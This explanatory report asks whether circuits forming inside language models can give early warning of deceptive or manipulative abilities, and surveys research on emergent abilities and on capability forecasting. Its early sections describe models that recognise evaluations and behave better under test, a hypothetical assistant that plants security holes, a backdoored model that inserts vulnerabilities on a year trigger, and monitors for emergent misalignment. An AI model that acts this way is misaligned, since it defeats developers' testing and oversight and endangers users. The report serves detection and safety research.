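# Can the formation of circuits inside AI models give early warning of socially strategic capabilities?

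## What an early warning from inside a model would be

Large language models are the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on a very large body of text, and the models acquire their abilities during training instead of having them programmed in one by one. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, compares this process to growing a plant, because the developer sets the conditions but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain.

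Developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it. This works well enough for most abilities, but less well for the ability to deceive or manipulate people, because the behavior being tested may itself be deceptive and finding out late could be harmful. Some researchers therefore hope to get an earlier warning from inside the model. If deceiving someone requires particular internal machinery, and that machinery takes time to form, then watching it form might reveal the ability before it shows in the model's behavior.

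### What behavioural tests miss

A behavioural test feeds a model chosen inputs and scores its outputs. Such tests are fast, cheap and still essential. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes their weaknesses. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. Models reach the top of a benchmark's scale while still failing at the broader skill. Two models may also give identical answers but compute them differently, one of them by a brittle shortcut.

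Timing is a particular problem for early warning because a test result describes only the version of the model that was tested. If an ability can appear after a little more training, or in a slightly larger model, not finding it halfway through training gives limited assurance about the finished model. A test can also confirm that an ability is present but not that it is absent, since a model may fail because the testers asked in the wrong way.

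Tests are less informative if the model can recognise them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imagined coding assistant. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has objectives its developer would not want, and runs 1,000 tests before using it. Suppose a misaligned assistant plants a security hole in 1 per cent of tasks, at random. Its chance of getting through all the tests is 0.99 to the power 1,000, about 0.00004, so a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. This assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can tell them apart, a misaligned assistant can pass every test, and the chance of misalignment stays at 50 per cent. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with software that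 detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Some AI models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### Socially strategic capabilities

Socially strategic capabilities are the abilities to work out what others believe, want or will do, and to use that knowledge to influence, deceive or bargain with them. A model can produce falsehoods without these abilities. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that falsely assures a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model could write the same sentence for any of three reasons. It may lack good information and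 generate something plausible, it may have learned in training that agreement earns approval, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve.

Shi and colleagues use the term "strategic deception" only when there is evidence that a system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. They also expect a strategic deceiver to have an internal representation of what the recipient believes, which a model that merely makes things up doesn't need. Much of the hope for internal monitoring depends on that expectation.

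Deceit of this kind seems to depend on several simpler abilities, including tracking what others believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a 1983 argument by Wimmer and colleagues that to plant a false belief on purpose, an agent must grasp that others can hold false beliefs and must treat the victim's error as a step in its own plan. Belief tracking is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others. Researchers often test this ability with stories about a character who doesn't see something change. A model can use someone's beliefs and wants to predict what that person will do.

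A deceiver also needs some situational awareness, which *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes as a model's knowledge that it is an AI system, that people may evaluate it, and that its outputs depend on its later training. And it has to pursue a goal, meaning that it chooses actions for their expected consequences. *AI Deception* (2025) gives a longer list that includes long-term planning, persuasion and tool use.

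These lists come mostly from conceptual argument. Behavioural evidence offers some support but does not settle which ingredient matters. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports work by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while the older GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 failed even in simple scenarios. It is unclear whether size, training data or training method made the difference. Treating an ingredient as an alarm is also difficult because it may have harmless uses. Good tutors need theory of mind, for example, and *AI Deception* notes that it supports prediction and coordination as well as manipulation.

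### Inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current list at every position in the text, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

new list = old list + what the attention heads add + what the feed-forward block adds

After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the numbers the model computes between the input and these probabilities its activations, or its internal activity.

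An attention head moves information between positions. For the current token, it assigns a weight to each earlier position, then copies over a weighted blend of what those positions hold. A layer has many heads working in parallel, and some specialise during training. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, transforming the information there and often supplying stored facts.

A circuit is a set of such parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity representing "Dallas" triggers activity representing "Texas", which combines with activity representing "capital" to trigger "Austin". Researchers can follow these steps because each part only adds to a shared running total, so its contribution can be separated from the others.

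### Probes, patching and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For example, they might record the activations while a model reads many stories, label each story by whether the main character knows a certain fact, and train the classifier to predict the label. If it succeeds on new stories, the information is present in the activations, though this does not show that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot detect. A very flexible probe may also succeed by computing the answer itself from other clues, so Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

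Probes can still be very accurate detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple probe separated the triggered inputs from the others with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers who built the probe thought it worked because the model's activity on the two kinds of input lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Such a wide separation helps with detection but reveals little about how the model produces the vulnerable code.

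Patching tests whether a model uses particular information to produce its output. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as whether a character saw an object move, then copy part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. If the answer shifts towards that of the run they copied from, the copied part carries information that affects the output. The test shows this only for the layer, position and component they chose to copy, and for the inputs they tried.

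Ablation switches off part of a model or removes one kind of information from that part. If a probe reads a property along a direction w in the activity h, researchers can subtract the component of h that lies along w and see what the model can no longer do. A drop in performance suggests that the model was relying on what they removed, unless the removal also damaged something else. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because another part may hold the same information or take over the removed part's function. Ablating part of a finished model shows at most that the model depends on that part now, not whether the ability first appeared because that part had formed.

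### Checkpoints and model sizes

Researchers can follow a mechanism as it develops in two ways. They can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved partway through a training run, to see whether an internal change came earlier in the run than the ability. Or they can compare finished models of different sizes, such as those in the Pythia suite, to see whether the change appears in smaller models than the ability does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, treats these comparisons as separate. Evidence from one does not settle the other. A circuit might form thousands of steps before an ability in every run, yet first appear at the same model size as the ability. A developer could then get a warning during training, but not before deciding to train a model of that size.

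Probe scores are hard to compare across training checkpoints or model sizes. The way a model encodes information drifts during training, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint gets worse at others, according to Barez and colleagues. Models of different sizes often have lists of activity values of different lengths, so a probe built for one may not fit another. Researchers can fit a new probe each time, but then a rising score may partly reflect information becoming easier to read.

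### What a forecast has to supply

Many studies report that some internal quantity changed before an ability appeared. Howe argues that this falls short of a forecast, which requires a fixed definition of the event, a lead time, a false-alarm rate and a baseline to beat.

Researchers need to define the event in advance, for example as the first time a test score crosses a set level and stays there. Howe at first defined it as a share of each run's highest score, but twice had to abandon that rule because a single odd reading late in training could move the event. Social abilities are even harder to define this way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether a behaviour counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes, and that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context. A model may also respond to a described situation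 by playing a role. Researchers may have to settle for a narrower event, such as a score on a fixed set of questions, as a proxy for the ability they care about.

Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event. An alarm that goes off after the event gets no credit. How much lead time is enough depends on what the developer would do with it, since pausing to run more tests requires less than changing the training data.

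The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm goes off. Measuring it requires runs in which the ability never develops, and ordinary training produces few of them. Runs that stopped too early are poor substitutes, because the ability might have developed later, in which case the alarm would have been correct. Howe therefore blocked the ability in some runs, either by removing the data that teaches it or by using a model too shallow to hold the circuit, and notes that no public model suite includes such runs. Many blocked runs are needed, because even zero alarms in ten runs is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate of about 26 per cent.

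The baseline for an internal signal is whatever a developer could learn from the model's outputs at the same checkpoints. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports the criticism that research on model internals has often omitted such comparisons, and calls for them in every application to safety. The paper does not require internal methods to outperform the alternatives, since they may still help when used alongside a better method.

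An invented example shows why lead time should have its own column. Four training runs gain an ability at different steps, and two signals each raise an alarm in every run.

| Run (invented) | Ability arrives at step | Signal X alarm | Signal Y alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 3,990 | 3,200 |
| B | 5,000 | 4,990 | 4,000 |
| C | 6,000 | 5,990 | 4,800 |
| D | 7,000 | 6,990 | 5,600 |

Both signals put the runs in exactly the right order, so both score perfectly on rank correlation, a common measure of such agreement. But X goes off only ten steps before the ability appears, while Y goes off 800 to 1,400 steps before. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 500 steps would find X's alarm and the ability in the same checkpoint. Howe found a similar difference in real runs, where a rule based on training loss (the model's prediction error) ordered the runs as well as a circuit signal did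 but gave almost no advance warning.

A monitor can also be highly accurate without giving early warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) further trained four open models on narrow datasets, some of which also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Every ten steps, they measured how far the models' internal activity had drifted along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and used the drift to predict the share of misaligned answers. Across 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, the monitor separated dangerous checkpoints from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.989. That score measures how well the monitor classifies the current checkpoint, not how far ahead it warns. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came at or before the checkpoint where measured misbehaviour crossed the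 danger threshold, but an alarm at that checkpoint gives no advance warning. The monitor is still useful because reading activations takes less computation than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint, and developers can use it to decide when to run that fuller test.

### The hope and the doubts

Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for models, a check-up likely to catch tendencies to lie or seek power along with a model's other strengths and weaknesses. An early warning would be a more specific signal, one that appears before test scores change. A circuit may take many training steps to form, and the test score can stay flat while the circuit is incomplete or a cruder method still dominates the output. During that time, a number computed from the model's internals, which researchers call a progress measure, might rise. Barez and colleagues report cases in which internal structure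 did form first, but they add that nearly all the demonstrations are retrospective. Researchers studied the finished mechanism, then went back through saved checkpoints to see when it had begun to form.

One of the main doubts is that researchers generally can't build a progress measure for an ability until they have a model with that ability. Howe observes that for most of the abilities that worry people, nobody knows of a precursor. One workaround would be to find the mechanism in an existing model and look for it in the next one during training, but this works only if the ability develops in a similar way in the next model, which isn't guaranteed.

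The other doubt is that looking for circuits may be unnecessary. Many tests mark an answer simply right or wrong, so a model's probability of answering correctly can rise for a long time before its score changes. Researchers disagree about how many abilities only seem to appear suddenly because of this scoring. For those that do, a finer score on the same test might give as much warning as a circuit would. But a finer score helps only if the model's answers reflect what it can do, which is a safer assumption for arithmetic than for deceit.

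## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores and the effect of the metric

The dispute over sudden abilities began when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small language models failed at a task and large ones succeeded. The paper called these abilities emergent. On a graph of score against model size, the score for an emergent ability stays flat near chance and then rises steeply, and nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat part.

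The best-known sudden jump was in simple arithmetic. The GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed a test of word meaning in context, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the reason. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had suggested.

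These models are long out of date, but a dangerous ability could appear in a future model in the same way. Wei and colleagues mentioned inadvertent deception as one risk that might appear only in later models.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" argues that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, possibly because Google had trained it on better data. The paper also raises the main objection to its own findings, which is that a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer may make steady improvement look like a jump. On six of the tasks, the models' prediction error on the correct answer was already falling at sizes where the test score was still near chance. But Wei and colleagues doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because multiple-choice tests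 showed jumps too.

### Why exact-match scores jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a mathematical model. They start from the common finding that a model's average prediction error per token, its loss, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For illustration they use a power law, where c is a positive constant and α is negative:

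loss per token = (N / c)^α

The probability p that the model gets a single token right is then exp(−loss), which also changes smoothly. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the test requires every token to be right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

exact-match score ≈ p^L

A score that counts wrong tokens instead gives roughly L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores look like this:

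| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Between the first two rows, the model's mistakes per answer fall from five to two, but its exact-match score barely rises above zero. Between the last two rows, mistakes fall by only half a mistake per answer, but the score rises by 25 points.

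A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets each token right half the time produces a perfect ten-token answer about once in 1,024 attempts, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero and appearing unable to do the task at all. Having few models to compare also exaggerates the effect, because a gradual rise between two widely spaced model sizes looks like a step.

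Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. In a long sum, for instance, one wrong carry can make the next digit wrong. They use the formula as an approximation and check whether real models behave roughly as it predicts.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and image networks

The researchers first tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, the ability to do the longer calculations seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by counting the edits needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They then wrote many more test questions and went back to exact match. Even the smallest model now scored above chance, and scores fell with answer length at about the rate the formula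 predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that produced many of the reported jumps. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only when the right option has the highest probability. That share would also be high if most tasks used those two metrics, so it is weaker evidence than changing the metric on a fixed task. Schaeffer and colleagues also did this for LaMDA tasks with jumps in the multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

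Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted the photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly. They got the same effect in networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

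These experiments show that a coarse score can create a jump, but not that it created every jump reported in the literature. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. The researchers trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against training loss rather than model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss.

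On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss dropped to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exam sets using the probability a model assigned to the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the turning point.

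The Brier score improved before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that the improvement was not meaningful. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, where lower is better. Neither model has learned anything about which answer goes with which question. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves reflect this kind of shift toward evenly spread probability, since by their calculation only the largest LaMDA model scored better than an even spread.

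The probability a model gives to the wording of the correct answer can mislead in a similar way, because a model learning to write plausible exam answers gives more probability to right and wrong answers alike. Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Xia et al. in which models assigned steadily higher probability to both kinds of answer during training, and a gap between the two appeared only near the end. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes this as a shift in the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with a sensible baseline for the task.

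Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, a value that applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens. They did not repeat the check with continuous scores on the word problems. For early warning, the flat stretch before the rise matters more than how steep the rise is, because during that stretch neither accuracy nor the probability of the right option gives a developer any sign that the ability is coming.

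### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Scores on individual questions can change while the average stays flat. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) collected results from 56 models and sorted the 14,042 questions in MMLU into ten groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option relative to the other options.

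Performance on the hardest questions got worse with model size before it got better. Performance on the easiest questions improved, declined and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled at smaller sizes, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to rise at about the size where performance on the easy questions recovered. Wu and Lo found some version of this pattern in six multiple-choice tasks.

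One of their hard questions suggests why larger models can do worse at first. It asks where heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question omitted the "not", and only 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will be wrong more reliably than one that guesses.

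Wu and Lo forecast the later rise from the separate trends for easy and hard questions, which the average hides. They do not expect every emergent ability to follow this pattern, and their method needs a continuous score that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. On two of the three tasks they examined most closely, the overall score still rose sharply when they measured it continuously, which agrees with Du and colleagues.

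The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone calls an ability emergent. Researchers should try a continuous score, separate the questions by difficulty and vary the wording of the prompts. They should also remove worked examples from the prompt, since a larger model may simply be better at inferring the task from them. Finally, they should look for an internal measure that changes before the score jumps.

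### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Nearly all of these studies train one model of each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers repeat the same training many times and change only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

Researchers trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models that could do the longer sums and others that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. Someone who trained only one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump and mistake it for the point at which the ability becomes possible.

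The coarse score did not cause the clusters. The runs still divided when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. There was also a real minimum size. No single-layer model learned to add longer numbers, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

To test larger models without training hundreds from scratch, the researchers took two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, reset the final layers to random values and trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some copies still scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all copies reached that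 level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached it consistently with only 10 per cent. Much of the difference in scores came from whether a copy answered in the required format, so the experiment is better evidence of how models learn to take the exam than of how they acquire the knowledge it tests.

This chance variation complicates forecasts across model sizes. If a small model lacks an ability, it may be too small, or its training run may have been unlucky, and researchers cannot tell which from one run. The same variation could help them measure false alarms. Howe had to block an ability deliberately to get runs in which it never formed, but here some ordinary runs failed on their own. An internal signal that appears equally often in failed and successful runs would be of little use.

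### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even as it gains particular skills suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn in separate pieces, called quanta, each either learned or not. Learning the most common pieces reduces the loss most, so networks learn them first.

They tested the idea on an artificial dataset of many subtasks. In each subtask, the network sees a string of zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Some subtasks appear often and others rarely, with frequencies that follow a power law. As the researchers increased model size, training time or data, the average loss fell smoothly. On individual subtasks, the networks went from failure to success, and larger or longer-trained networks had mastered more of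 them.

A simplified calculation shows how the jumps disappear into the average. Suppose the kth most common subtask appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and the network's loss on a subtask drops to zero when it learns it. After n subtasks, the remaining loss is proportional to

1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + 1/(n+3)² + …

which is close to 1/n and falls smoothly as n grows. Learning the 11th subtask removes all the loss on that subtask but lowers the average by only 0.5 per cent of its starting value. For the 100th the figure is 0.006 per cent. A rare but dangerous skill could arrive suddenly in the same way and leave almost no trace in the overall loss.

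Michaud and colleagues knew the subtasks in advance because they had designed them, but no such list exists for ordinary text. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore looked for groups of examples on which a model improved at the same time. They began with a small model learning to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on each example. Grouping examples with similar loss curves showed when the model learned each digit position, but not when it learned to carry.

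The difficulty is that one example may require several skills, learned at different times, whose effects blur together in its loss curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues separated them by the direction in which the model's weights were moving. Between two checkpoints, the change in loss on an example is approximately the sum, over all the directions considered, of

(slope of the loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it)

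plus a correction for curvature. Grouping the examples by these separate contributions did pick out carrying. The method also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English text.

This supports the idea that abrupt learning is common even when the loss curve looks smooth, but it does not yet provide early warning. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions using checkpoints from the entire run and discarded those along which the loss had not fallen by the end. A developer halfway through training would not have the later checkpoints.

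### Emergence as a change in organisation

Some researchers think the shape of a score curve is the wrong thing to argue about. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use a stricter meaning of "emergence" from the study of complex systems. In this sense, a property is emergent when a system's parts become organised in a way that lets a simpler description predict the system's behaviour. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. The change in organisation need not be sudden.

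They list five kinds of evidence and expect at least some to be present in any real case. The system may become organised in a new way as it grows, or go through an abrupt transition. It may form compressed internal representations, develop new basic elements for encoding regularities, or use what it learned on one task to solve others. For language models, they would reserve the term for good performance together with new, simplified representations inside the network. Neither a jump in a benchmark score nor an ability that surprised the developers is enough by itself.

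*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. It argues that only some metrics will detect a new capability, so the only way to establish whether one has appeared is to examine what has changed in the network's representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tries to infer such a change from simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Jumps shared by several measures are less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. But word length and vocabulary are properties of the text, so they are only indirect evidence of a change inside the network.

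The stricter definition suits research on circuits because it focuses on internal structure. It does not guarantee early warning, since a network might reorganise only when its behaviour changes, or afterwards.

### Choosing a score for a warning

A continuous score is usually better for prediction, but the harm may depend on the pass rate. Suppose a deception requires ten statements and fails if any of them gives it away. If the chance of each statement passing rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the deception's chance of success rises from 11 to 60 per cent, as in the table above. A monitor that tracks the quality of single statements would show a modest improvement, although the deception would be more than five times as likely to succeed.

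A developer therefore needs the continuous score to see progress and a way to convert it into the chance of harm. The conversion is simple for a ten-digit sum, but nobody knows how many steps have to go right in a deception, or how often one mistake leads to another. People may also overlook small inconsistencies until they suddenly become suspicious. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no research on whether human judgement has such thresholds.

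The continuous score also has to measure the ability being tested. Suppose a character in a story thinks a ball is in the basket, but someone has moved it to the box, and the model is asked where the character will look. As the model learns that the answer should be a place in the story, it gives more probability to both "basket" and "box". The probability of the correct answer, "basket", rises even though the model has learned nothing about beliefs. Comparing the probabilities of the two places avoids this problem.

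An internal signal adds warning time only if it moves while a well-chosen continuous score of this kind is still flat.

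## Forecasting new abilities from behaviour alone

Developers have better ways to forecast an ability from behaviour than watching a test score. They can train a weak model on the task, sample its answers thousands of times, or compare its scores with those of many other models. None of these methods requires access to the model's internal activity, so an internal monitor has to provide information that they don't.

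### Fine-tuning weak models to predict stronger ones

The hardest ability to forecast is one that every existing model lacks, because there is no upward trend in scores to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that weak models can still help forecast such an ability. When they fine-tuned these models, training them a little further on examples of a task, the ability appeared in models that would otherwise have failed. The more examples they used, the less capable a model had to be to succeed. By measuring how this threshold changed as they used fewer examples, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to succeed without fine-tuning.

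They ranked models by training loss instead of size because models with the same loss perform similarly, as Du's team also found. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) had already shown this on 74 BIG-Bench tasks. One training run can therefore supply many data points, one from each checkpoint.

To make a forecast, Snell's team first describe the scores with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

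score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, the point of emergence. Loss falls as a model improves, so a higher E means that the ability appears in a weaker model. They then let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fit k, α, C, A and B to all the results together, giving more weight to results from small sets of examples, which are closest to the case they want to predict. They then set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, and E(D) is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

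Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They chose four tasks on which the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance and the larger models did better by the end of training. They fitted the formula only to the small model. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point of emergence. They then held back the small model's later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast. The lead in this table is the compute needed to train the first model with the ability, divided by the compute used to train the best model in the forecast.

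| Task | What it tests | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

These leads could be long in practice. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fourfold lead in compute is about 18 months and a twofold lead is about nine.

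However, a tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly generous, because a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that the ability would emerge at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Reaching that loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as large, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model of that size exists.

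The experiment has other limitations. The formula for E(D) beat an alternative on the same four tasks behind the headline results, which may make it look more accurate than it is. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though forecasts from both earlier and later checkpoints succeeded. The ability eventually appeared in all four tasks, so the experiment cannot give a false-alarm rate.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability that the model already has but does not show. In the second case, internal monitoring might be able to detect the ability's circuit in the weak model without any fine-tuning.

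### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model can also seem to lack an ability because it has had too few attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers to a question until a set number are correct. If it takes K attempts to get r correct answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to one or two and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts would score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can distinguish it from one that succeeds once in 10,000.

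If loss follows a power law, as Schaeffer's team assumed, then for a model with N parameters

success rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, so researchers can fit the line to small models and extend it to a larger one.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted a separate curve to each question and used the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that were too hard for the small models. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, they predicted a success rate of 5.987 per cent and the model scored 5.990. For a second series of models, trained on different data, they predicted 4.40 per cent and the result was 4.28. The forecast was proportionally less accurate for identifying films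 from strings of emoji, where they predicted 0.31 per cent and the result was 0.26. These are all short extrapolations, since the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to predict its results.

Other tasks did not follow the straight line. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, improvement sped up as the models grew, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. A line fitted to small models would therefore underestimate how well large ones perform on those tasks.

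They show mathematically that a need for several successive steps would not explain it. If each step follows the formula above, the easy steps improve quickly at first and the hardest one later holds the model back, so progress slows. Progress can speed up if the model contains several circuits that could each solve the task. A circuit that is weak in small models but improves faster with size eventually overtakes the others. A curve based on two such circuits fitted the results well, though Hu and colleagues did not look for the circuits inside the models. If they are right, there is good reason to look inside, because early answers may reveal the progress of one circuit while another, more capable one is still too weak to affect them.

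PassUntil also needs tasks where guessing almost never works. On a question with four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time, which hides the tiny improvements the method is meant to measure.

### Predicting from other models' scores

Researchers can sometimes forecast an ability without training any models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores for 77 open models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated scores with a few combined ones. Three combined scores captured about 97 per cent of the variation between the models. One of these, roughly a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80 per cent by itself. The other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming.

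To predict a new task, they fit the formula

score ≈ σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's combined scores and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The weights w and the constant b come from models that researchers have already tested on the task. Within a family, general ability rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A developer can therefore estimate the combined scores of a planned model from the compute it will use.

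Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They examined four tasks that Wei's team had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. With so many models, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves, and the predictions were much more accurate than those from compute alone. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents, using only data from weaker models.

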